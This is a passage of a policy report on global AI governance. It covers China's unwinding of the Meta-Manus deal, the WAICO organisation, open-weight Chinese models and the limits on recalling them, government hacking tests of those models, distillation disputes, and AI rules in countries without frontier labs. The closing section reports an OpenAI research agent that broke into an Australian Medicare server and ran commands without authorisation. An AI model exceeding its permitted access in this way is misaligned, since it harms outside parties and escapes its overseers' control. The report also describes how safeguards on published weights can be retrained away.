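The commerce ministry had mentioned several other laws in January, but no public finding shows that Manus broke them. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) argues that the transfer of Manus's algorithms probably raised serious concerns under technology export controls. Chambers is more cautious, because the most relevant entry in the export catalogue covers some AI interfaces only if they are designed for Chinese or minority languages. Chambers's position is stronger, since nothing public shows that Manus's technology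 fits the entry.

### What still tied Manus to China

Manus's staff were a weak tie to China by the time of the sale. In December 2025 the company reported 105 employees, all in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. Its technology was a stronger tie, because engineers in Beijing had built the first version. The founder, Xiao Hong, also still owned 28 per cent of the Beijing company in early 2025. Zhou counts data connected to China as another tie, but Manus has not said how much it held.

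These ties help explain why China could claim authority, but they explain less about why anyone obeyed. The founders were probably the main reason for that. The Financial Times reported that China had restricted two of them from leaving during the review. The Wall Street Journal described this as guidance rather than a formal ban, and the commerce ministry said it was not aware of the matter. If the reports are right, China had control over the movements of two people whom Meta had paid to acquire. Chang called the deal an "acquihire", a purchase made as much for the staff as for the product.

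Meta also had Chinese advertising revenue to lose. China blocks Facebook, but Chinese companies advertise on it to customers abroad, and Meta earned about $18 billion from them in 2024, or 11 per cent of its revenue. Meta insisted that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", but it did not contest the order, according to *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block* (Stanciuc, 2026).

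Control of supply fits best of the five routes, because China had power over people and know-how that Meta wanted. Market access may have helped. The evidence that a foreign firm changed its conduct is much stronger here than for most AI rules, since Meta gave up a company it had already bought.

### How the sale came undone

Manus's earlier shareholders, including Tencent, ZhenFund and HongShan, bought the company back from Meta for $2 billion, according to market sources cited in Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). That is close to what Meta had reportedly paid. In June, Stan (2026) had reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that the founders were looking for $1 billion towards a buyback. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China that month, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back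 AI firm from Meta* (2026). That would have reversed its move to Singapore legally as well as in practice.

Manus said legal requirements forced it to delete some user data created since the day the sale was announced, and users had 12 days to download their work. Meta's engineers, however, kept what they had learned from Manus in the meantime. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted by Forster and Kua, considered this secondary because, in her view, China mainly wanted to deter other founders from taking sensitive technology abroad without permission.

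Singapore had little part in this. Its government first commented in July, saying that China's action had not violated local law and that Singapore respected the security concerns of both China and the United States, according to Caixin Global's *Singapore Says China Didn't Violate Local Laws by Blocking the Meta-Manus Deal* (2026).

The order may not stop every such move. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) reported a growing view that others could still succeed. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Forster and Kua that founders now had to stay in China or genuinely relocate even sooner. A company that starts in Singapore, with no Beijing engineers and no Chinese shareholding, would give the review office far fewer grounds to intervene. But the founders' nationality and families might still tie them to China, and the office has never published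 how much connection to China it needs to intervene.

The United States has used similar reasoning. In 2020 its foreign investment committee ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to sell the app's American business, three years after the purchase from which that business grew. In early 2026 TikTok's American operations moved to a joint venture in which ByteDance keeps less than 20 per cent. As Chambers stresses, the main difference was procedural. Congress published its reasons and the Supreme Court heard TikTok's challenge, while China gave Manus and Meta a one-line statement.

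### Who has joined China's AI organisation

China has also tried to gain influence by inviting other countries to join a new organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. No country had formally announced that it would join before that day, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026).

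Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37:

| Region | Members |
|---|---|
| Asia (16, counting Russia) | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
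| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

In November China became the first country to ratify the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization (Brasil de Fato, *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial*, 2026). That month a foreign ministry spokesman said the organization had 38 founding members, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026).

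WAICO's membership hardly overlaps with America's partnerships. Pax Silica members such as Japan, Singapore and India are not in WAICO. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil are in WAICO, and they are also among the five countries that the United States added to its chip licence list in November. Washington cited the risk that chips would be diverted to China, so their addition doesn't show that it was punishing them for joining WAICO.

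WAICO has not yet made any safety rules. Its priorities are training and technical help for developing countries, matching AI suppliers with buyers, and supporting the United Nations. A council of members will make its decisions. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice. If they do, it will probably be because Chinese companies supply and install the systems, which is a stronger influence than anything in the founding agreement.

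There is little evidence that other states have copied China's AI rules. Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025, but it sorts systems by risk, which looks more European than Chinese. Labelling is the most likely candidate for imitation because so many governments now want it. But the EU passed its labelling requirement in 2024, before China adopted its current rules, although China's took effect first.

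### Whose safety policies Chinese developers follow

Chinese developers follow the CAC's tests for domestic products because they have to. Their few frameworks for catastrophic risks resemble Western ones. In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. As in the Seoul text, the companies promised to test their models by trying to make them misbehave and to be more open about risks.

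In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed developer, published the closest Chinese equivalent to Anthropic's policy, a framework produced with the consultancy Concordia AI. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. METR proposed the same approach in 2023, with different labels. But METR's late-2025 list of published policies included no Chinese company, not even Zhipu, which had promised a policy at Seoul.

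Chinese experts have since moved closer to that approach. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. They also want thresholds set in advance and a way to roll back or shut down the system. They define frontier AI by its capabilities rather than by a computing threshold, so their definition can cover efficient models that the American laws miss.

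The report's named contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, but not DeepSeek or Moonshot. One of its three leaders works at Cambridge, so joint authorship may explain some of its resemblance to Western policies. The report states that it does not represent any institution's position, so it does not bind these companies. Chinese developers seem to have adopted the terms used in American safety policies more than the practice of publishing such policies.

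### What Trump and Xi agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but did not describe any. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported that, according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

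US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included this in their published accounts.

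Bessent's version would cover far more decisions than the 2024 one, including the choice of targets for drones. But without an agreed text, each government can decide what counts as a military decision and how much a human has to do to be "involved".

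## Published model weights that no government can recall

China's chatbot rules mostly apply only on the mainland, but Chinese developers also publish the models behind their chatbots for anyone in the world to download. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, published its R1 model this way in January 2025, and Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai publish models too. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Download counts only roughly indicate use, because software often downloads the same file many times.

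### What is in a weights file

A weights file is a very long list of numbers. To answer a question, a program turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a fixed order, and calculates the probability of each possible next piece of text. It picks one and repeats the process. Developers usually publish the weights with a short description of that order and a licence. Because the weights are data and not a program, they cannot notify the developer when someone runs them or check whether that person has permission.

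Moonshot's Kimi K3, published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, they would fit on an ordinary external hard drive, and someone with a fast home connection of one gigabit per second could download them in a little over six hours. Every copy works as well as the original. Moonshot could delete its page or publish a safer version, but it couldn't delete other people's copies or make anyone update them.

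A closed model works only through its maker's servers, which is why Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 worldwide within hours in June 2026. DeepSeek offers its models through an app and as downloads. It can close an app user's account, but it cannot shut off a downloaded copy or see what people do with it. CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's testing body for AI, itself ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud computers with Nvidia chips when it evaluated the model in April 2026.

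### What travels with the weights

| | DeepSeek's own service | A downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and political slant from training | Present | Present at first, but users can change them |
| Extra filters on questions and answers | DeepSeek chooses them | Only those the user adds |
| Registration with Chinese regulators | Needed for a public service on the mainland | Needed only if the user offers such a service |
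| Monitoring for misuse | DeepSeek can do it | DeepSeek cannot do it |
| Reports of accidents | DeepSeek can find out and report | DeepSeek may never hear of them |
| Recall | DeepSeek can switch the model off | Impossible |

NIST (2026), the agency that houses CAISI, warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust.

Retraining can also remove the political slant. CAISI listed censorship among the risks in its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in 2025. By then the American company Perplexity had already retrained R1 to answer questions on subjects that China censors, and had published the result as R1 1776. China's rules on political content had shaped the answers R1 gave users abroad, but a foreign company could undo their effect by retraining the published weights.

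DeepSeek released R1 under the standard MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell copies if they keep the copyright notice. Z.ai used the same licence for GLM-5.2 and advertised it as having "no regional limits", according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Other licences are stricter. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 required very large commercial products to display the model's name, and Meta did not license the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 to companies based in the EU. But a licence does not physically stop anyone, so to enforce it a developer has to discover a breach and then sue.

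DeepSeek therefore greatly affects what people abroad can do but has hardly any control over how they do it. It is not a core for them, since they don't have to adjust to its rules. It may still affect its competitors' rules. Google DeepMind's policy lets the company consider how well other developers protect similar models, and a published model with weak safeguards stays available for that comparison.

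### What the American tests of DeepSeek found

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks before seeing the results. The table shows results for six of the nine, with two American models for comparison.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32%, estimated from part of the test |
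| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

To combine the tests, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations that treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. The probability of success depends only on θ − δ and is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, weighting each field equally.

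On the resulting scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 13 times as high. If DeepSeek solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of about two months. The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. The model came close to the American models on well-known public tests but did much worse on tests that CAISI had built or that developers could not see in advance. Developers can tune a model for public tests, even unintentionally, so CAISI's estimate is probably more accurate.

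CAISI belongs to the department that restricts chip sales to China, so it has some interest in finding Chinese models weak. But it reproduced DeepSeek's own result on the science questions, which makes a faulty set-up less likely. It also reported findings in DeepSeek's favour, including that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs.

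### From Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3

In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3's hacking skills, after Moonshot had launched the model as a service but before it published the weights. In one test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack successfully.

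In a second test, on 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models managed it on about 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The two institutes published their findings on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights four days later.

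Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August. Of the models Z.ai tried on the same browser test, only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. The delay gave defenders a short head start, but Z.ai could not require registration once the weights were public.

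Epoch AI's October 2026 test of GLM-5.3 is the most recent of these evaluations. Browser makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 do this for Firefox, and the model produced working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). This was a controlled test, but it shows that a model months behind the frontier can still be dangerous to people who are slow to update.

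### Italy blocks an app

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. The two Chinese companies behind it replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data and opened an investigation.

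The order did not cover the weights, so a company in Milan could still download R1 and run it on its own computers. That was not necessarily a failure, because the Garante was worried about Italians' data going to DeepSeek, and a company that runs the model itself sends DeepSeek no data. The omission would have been serious if the Garante had been worried about what the model could help people do.

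DeepSeek later changed its conduct for another Italian regulator. The competition authority opened a case in June 2025 because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts, and closed it in early 2026 after the company promised better warnings. Those warnings appear in DeepSeek's service, and a business that builds a chatbot on the weights has to write its own warnings.

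### Who answers for an open model in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer who publishes a model's weights for download is offering the model, and so is its provider. An open model is exempt from two of the four basic duties only if its licence lets people use, change and share it freely, and the developer publishes the weights and a description of the model's structure. A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use does not qualify.

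The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also treat anyone who modifies a model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Kimi K2.5, that threshold would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its training. A firm that uses 10²² operations to train it on Italian contract law would reach only about 0.5% of the threshold. Even if the firm crossed it, the firm's duties would normally cover only the modification.

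The firm in this example still has duties for the product it sells, such as labelling AI-made content, so European regulators have somebody nearby to hold responsible. But the test measures computing rather than danger, so a small modification that makes a model much more dangerous would not make the modifier a provider.

If the Commission ordered a provider to recall published weights, the provider could take them down from its own page, and regulators could press Hugging Face, which has an office in Paris, to remove other copies from its site. The order would not remove copies on private drives.

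### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. It lets a developer gain some of the stronger model's abilities, such as working through a mathematical problem in steps, without obtaining its weights. DeepSeek did this openly with its own model in January 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 to improve smaller models from Alibaba and Meta.

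When a Chinese company distills an American model, only questions and answers cross the border. American export controls probably do not cover these, so OpenAI and Anthropic restrict distillation through their terms of use, which are hard to enforce against a company in another country.

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from models including Claude and GPT since at least late 2024. The agencies accepted that distillation can be legitimate, but objected to its scale and to the breach of the American companies' terms. They described distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

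China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies on this pretext. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who had not read the reports but credited China's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry mostly defended distillation in general, which leaves open how much the six companies used it.

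Ten billion tokens distilled from another model would be less than a tenth of one per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. But developers need far less text in the last stages of training, when they teach a model to reason and follow instructions, and DeepSeek's 800,000 examples show how much a fairly small set can do. Reuters reported in November that an American official saw distillation as the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second account is more plausible, since distillation does not explain how Moonshot could train and run a model as large as Kimi K3.

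Distillation is easier to interrupt than the spread of published weights, because an American developer can block an account it catches distilling its model. But the developer cannot take back the answers a competitor has already collected.

### What a download is worth without the newest model

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, the policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that countries can rely on models a few months behind the best. Leicht argues that the frontier matters most where AI systems compete directly, as in hacking or financial trading, because whether a model is good enough depends on the opponent's model. Leicht also expects the followers to fall further behind as computing becomes more expensive.

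So far the lag shows no clear sign of growing. Raschka measured it on the day each model's weights came out:

| Model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 days |

These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, though some of the difference may be due to hosting companies running the models badly. In hacking, where Leicht's argument is strongest, the gap has narrowed. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

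China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a performance gap of about 3 per cent, but a small difference in scores can correspond to months of progress. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 8 per cent below Claude Fable 5.2, a lag of about three months.

Leicht's worry about computing has more support. Holding Kimi K3 in memory at one byte per weight takes about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, and serving thousands of people takes many more. A ministry in Nairobi can download the model in an afternoon and still lack the hardware to run it. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022 the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China about 10 per cent, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else.

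Smaller models need fewer chips. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, so three H200s could hold it. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the abilities of frontier models within a year. The chip shortage therefore limits how many people a country can serve with today's best open model, but it doesn't stop a small, determined group from using a model with last year's frontier abilities.

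Most organisations would rent computing power instead. CAISI did so for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and testers such as METR and Epoch AI have used outside hosting companies for private tests of Chinese models. Renting matters more as the models become more useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) states that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

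A government can order hosting companies to stop running a model, much as the United States used banks against gambling sites. If Washington gave American cloud companies such an order for Kimi K3, many businesses would lose it within days. They could switch to a host in another country that runs the same weights, which customers of Fable 5 could not do in June 2026. The order would seriously inconvenience a bank or a hospital, but it would be much less of an obstacle to a criminal running the model on a few rented chips.

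Leicht argues last that Chinese companies seem to be giving up open release. Alibaba had kept Qwen3-Max, its strongest model of September 2025, closed. But most evidence from the second half of 2026 suggests otherwise. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after its two-week delay, and Alibaba promised in July to release the weights of Qwen3.8. Users who would rather not depend on China can also use Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December, though it is about three months further behind.

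These companies could choose not to publish their next models, or Beijing could forbid publication. People abroad would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those models would fall further behind the frontier every month.

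## Countries that write AI rules without building frontier models

A country that builds no frontier model can download a fairly recent one, but that gives it no say in how developers train or test the next one. Many such countries are writing rules for these models anyway. Some of the rules resemble the EU's, but few oblige a developer to do anything.

### Twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues looked for such rules in twenty jurisdictions, as they stood on 30 July 2026. A jurisdiction qualified if, according to published estimates, no developer based there had trained a model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The EU counts as one of the twenty, alongside its members France and Germany. The others are Britain, Switzerland, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Australia, Canada, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa.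 The researchers chose these from the many that would have qualified for regional spread and partly for the languages their team could read, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

They read the original texts and recorded rules on general-purpose AI in four areas:

1. Risk assessment: who must look for risks that could cause a serious accident or disrupt a whole sector.
2. Evaluation: who must test a model, or check what its developer says about it.
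3. Prohibitions: what nobody may build or do, and who watches for breaches.
4. Incident reporting: who must tell the authorities after serious harm.

Researchers found 382 rules in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Only 85 of the rules, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of those and Brazil has 18, while half of the jurisdictions studied have no binding rules of their own.

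Coverage looks much better if non-binding rules count. The study reports sixteen jurisdictions with rules in at least three areas in its summary, but fifteen in its conclusion. Its main table matches sixteen if the EU law that binds Germany is counted for Germany, and fifteen if only Germany's own rules are.

Of 136 rules on evaluation, only six are in binding law, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model. One is the EU's requirement that developers test models with systemic risk. The other is Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, which only requires companies to make an effort to have "high-impact" AI checked and certified before they offer it. The study's headline finding, that no jurisdiction outside the EU puts a binding evaluation duty on a developer, is therefore still roughly right.

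Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on the results. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the models that companies choose to submit and cannot order changes to them.

Of the 127 bans, 90 address what people do with AI and only 24 address what a model can do. More than half of the bans do not specify who would notice a breach. Incident reporting has the fewest rules of any area, at 27, and outside the EU no model provider has a binding duty to report a serious accident.

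Schwab and colleagues recorded what the rules require, not whether anyone obeys them. A long, detailed guideline also adds more rules to their count than a short, strict law. They drew the four areas largely from the EU's AI Act and from OECD and G7 documents, so the EU was likely to score well, as they acknowledge. They left out national-security rules, many of which are secret. They used Anthropic's Claude to help extract about four-fifths of the records, though a researcher checked each one against the original text.

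### What other countries took from the EU

Other countries have copied the EU's rules on risky uses of AI much more than its rules on models. Several have adopted something like its "high-risk" category for fields such as hiring and credit, but none of the other jurisdictions has adopted its class of general-purpose AI models by name. The table compares the EU's duties for general-purpose models with the nearest rules in three other countries.

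| | EU | South Korea | Japan | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | AI Act (2024) | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | AI Promotion Act (2025) and a 2026 guideline on government purchasing | Bill 2338 of 2023, still not law in July 2026 |
| Computing threshold for extra duties | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, plus two other conditions | None | None |
| Risk assessment | Binding for models with systemic risk | Binding for models that meet all three conditions | Voluntary | Binding if the bill passes |
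| Testing | Binding for models with systemic risk | An effort to get high-impact AI certified | Required of companies that sell to the government | Binding if the bill passes |
| Accident reports | To the AI Office | No channel in the Act | From public bodies and their suppliers | Required if the bill passes, by a deadline that sector regulators would set |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won, roughly $20,000 | None | 50 million reais per violation |

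South Korea's law comes closest to the EU's. Both attach duties to the amount of computing used in training, apply to foreign companies, and require at least some of them to appoint a local representative. But the Korean computing threshold is ten times as high, the same as California's, and a model above it must also be state of the art and pose a severe risk before those duties apply.

If a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk, so the company must test it and report serious accidents. In South Korea the model falls outside the equivalent class, however dangerous it is. The Korean Act also does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, which the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to examine. Schwab and colleagues found only one Korean provision for reporting AI accidents, in a voluntary guideline for financial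 companies. In the summer of 2026 the Korean government was consulting on a notice that might add a reporting duty for the largest models.

Japan chose a law without penalties, under which the government mainly investigates harmful cases and gives advice. Its guideline on government purchasing is stricter, requiring a supplier to pass checks before officials start using its system and again after a major model update. A Japanese expert told researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Such guidance probably works better on a Japanese company that deals with the ministry every month than on a developer in San Francisco.

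Brazil's AI bill would put duties on developers, but it has been before Congress for more than three years. The country's binding rules come from other bodies. The council that governs the courts requires them to report accidents with generative AI within 72 hours, and the electoral court regulates anyone who distributes AI-made campaign material, but neither rule applies to the company that made the model.

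Kenya, Nigeria and Chile have also drafted strict bills without passing them. Chile's bill shows how a copied text can fail. Two Chilean experts expected it to go no further in its present form. One said the government's revised text closely followed the EU's AI Act, and that academics, businesses and campaign groups all opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill.

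These countries have mostly adopted European vocabulary and categories, without the penalties that would make a foreign developer change a model. Market size probably explains part of this, since a developer would lose far less by leaving Kenya than by leaving the EU.

### Leicht's case for bargaining

Anton Leicht thinks countries without frontier AI should worry less about regulating developers and more about keeping access to their models. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht assumes that AI keeps improving and that American developers take most of the profits. Americans could then tax those developers or vote to restrain them, but other countries would face AI-equipped criminals and cheaper foreign competitors without either power.

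Leicht sees protectionism as the main danger. A government worried about dependence makes its departments buy domestic AI. Companies that have to use second-rate models then fall behind foreign rivals and ask for protection too, so the barriers spread through the economy. Living standards might still rise, but the country would have less and less that the leading powers wanted. Leicht compares this to a society that kept improving its sailing ships during the Industrial Revolution.

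The alternative is for a government to offer land, electricity, money or political support for American-owned data centres in return for guaranteed access to the frontier models they run. Leicht thinks Washington would find it hard to break such a deal because it would lose computing power it had already paid for. Countries that host military bases or supply essential goods might get access without building anything. A country with access still has to use the models well. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that adapting frontier AI to government and the economy is a race in which middle powers can compete and even lead.

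Leicht argues against regulating development in another essay, *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (2026). As Schwab and colleagues summarise it, Leicht argues that middle powers' laws never did much to restrain frontier developers and are now counterproductive, and that treaties cannot bind an American government that treats control over its own AI as a strategic necessity. Leicht also argues that rules for foreign technology companies worked better when they attracted less political attention, and concludes that middle powers should regulate how people use AI.

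The Emirati campus is the best test so far of trading data center sites for access to AI. The deal brought in chips but did not protect Emiratis from the American order of June 2026. A deal that also covered models might have helped, but an American company would still have to obey an American export order, even if it had promised access in a contract.

The argument that Washington would be reluctant to break a deal also has a gap. The United States could stop Emiratis from using a model while American companies kept running the data centre for customers elsewhere. The host could threaten to cut off the electricity, but that would put its own investment at risk.

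### Rules on use, and joint demands

Schwab and colleagues reply that most of these countries already do what Leicht recommends. The great majority of their rules cover AI use by banks, public offices, online platforms and other organisations that a national regulator can easily reach.

Some of these rules have force even though they are only guidance. A bank can lose its licence for ignoring the Emirati central bank's guidance on AI. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that businesses disclose their use of AI to customers. Industry resisted at first, but according to a Chilean expert, chatbots on commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. For most of the 382 rules, there is no similar evidence that anyone outside the government changed their conduct.

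Rules on use have two weaknesses. They usually apply only to harms that the regulator already handled. A bank may have to report fraud or a service failure, but if its AI model goes wrong without causing either, there may be no duty to report it. They also come too late to change the model. Whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety training, which a regulator of banks or websites does not control.

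Joint demands might reach further. If several large economies asked for the same test results from every company that sold AI to their governments, a developer would have good reason to prepare them. Schwab and colleagues note that Leicht distinguishes requirements like these, which apply equally to domestic and foreign models, from rules that favour domestic suppliers. Leicht writes that large parts of Europe and East Asia already have rules favouring domestic suppliers. Schwab and colleagues found none, but they were looking for safety rules and could easily have missed a rule meant only to help local companies.

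A country could also use the EU's powers. Iradukunda proposes that countries record accidents using the harm categories in the EU's Code and share the records with the AI Office. The Office could then demand information from the developer or restrict the model in Europe. A country such as Kenya would gain some influence over a developer without having to punish it itself. But the AI Office would decide which cases to pursue, and Iradukunda warns that the better-resourced partner in such an arrangement tends to set the agenda.

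Governments have done little of this so far. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions define some form of general-purpose AI, but only the EU and South Korea use a computing threshold. The other fifteen describe the models or their outputs, and descriptions are harder to harmonise than a number. None of the jurisdictions has a body whose job is to combine accident reports from different developers, so if the same fault caused minor harm in ten countries, each might treat it as a local problem.

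### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password, read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

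OpenAI discovered the breach when it reviewed billions of past agent runs, and had documented it by 12 August. It told Australia on 10 September, in an email to an address for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first looked at the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

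The government therefore accounted for nine days of the delay and OpenAI for 83. Of those 83 days, 54 passed before OpenAI documented the breach and 29 afterwards. A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery could have saved about 26 days. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, because a company cannot report a breach it has not noticed. To shorten that period, Australia would have to require developers to monitor their agents.

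At the time Australia could require very little. The only accident-reporting rule for AI providers that Schwab and colleagues found there was voluntary. Australian laws on data breaches and critical infrastructure generally require the organisation that suffers a breach to report it, not the owner of the software that caused it. The main hacking offences require a person to have intended the access, which is hard to show when an AI agent chose the method itself. Several Australian experts wanted prosecutors to charge OpenAI anyway. In November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not directly answer when asked whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

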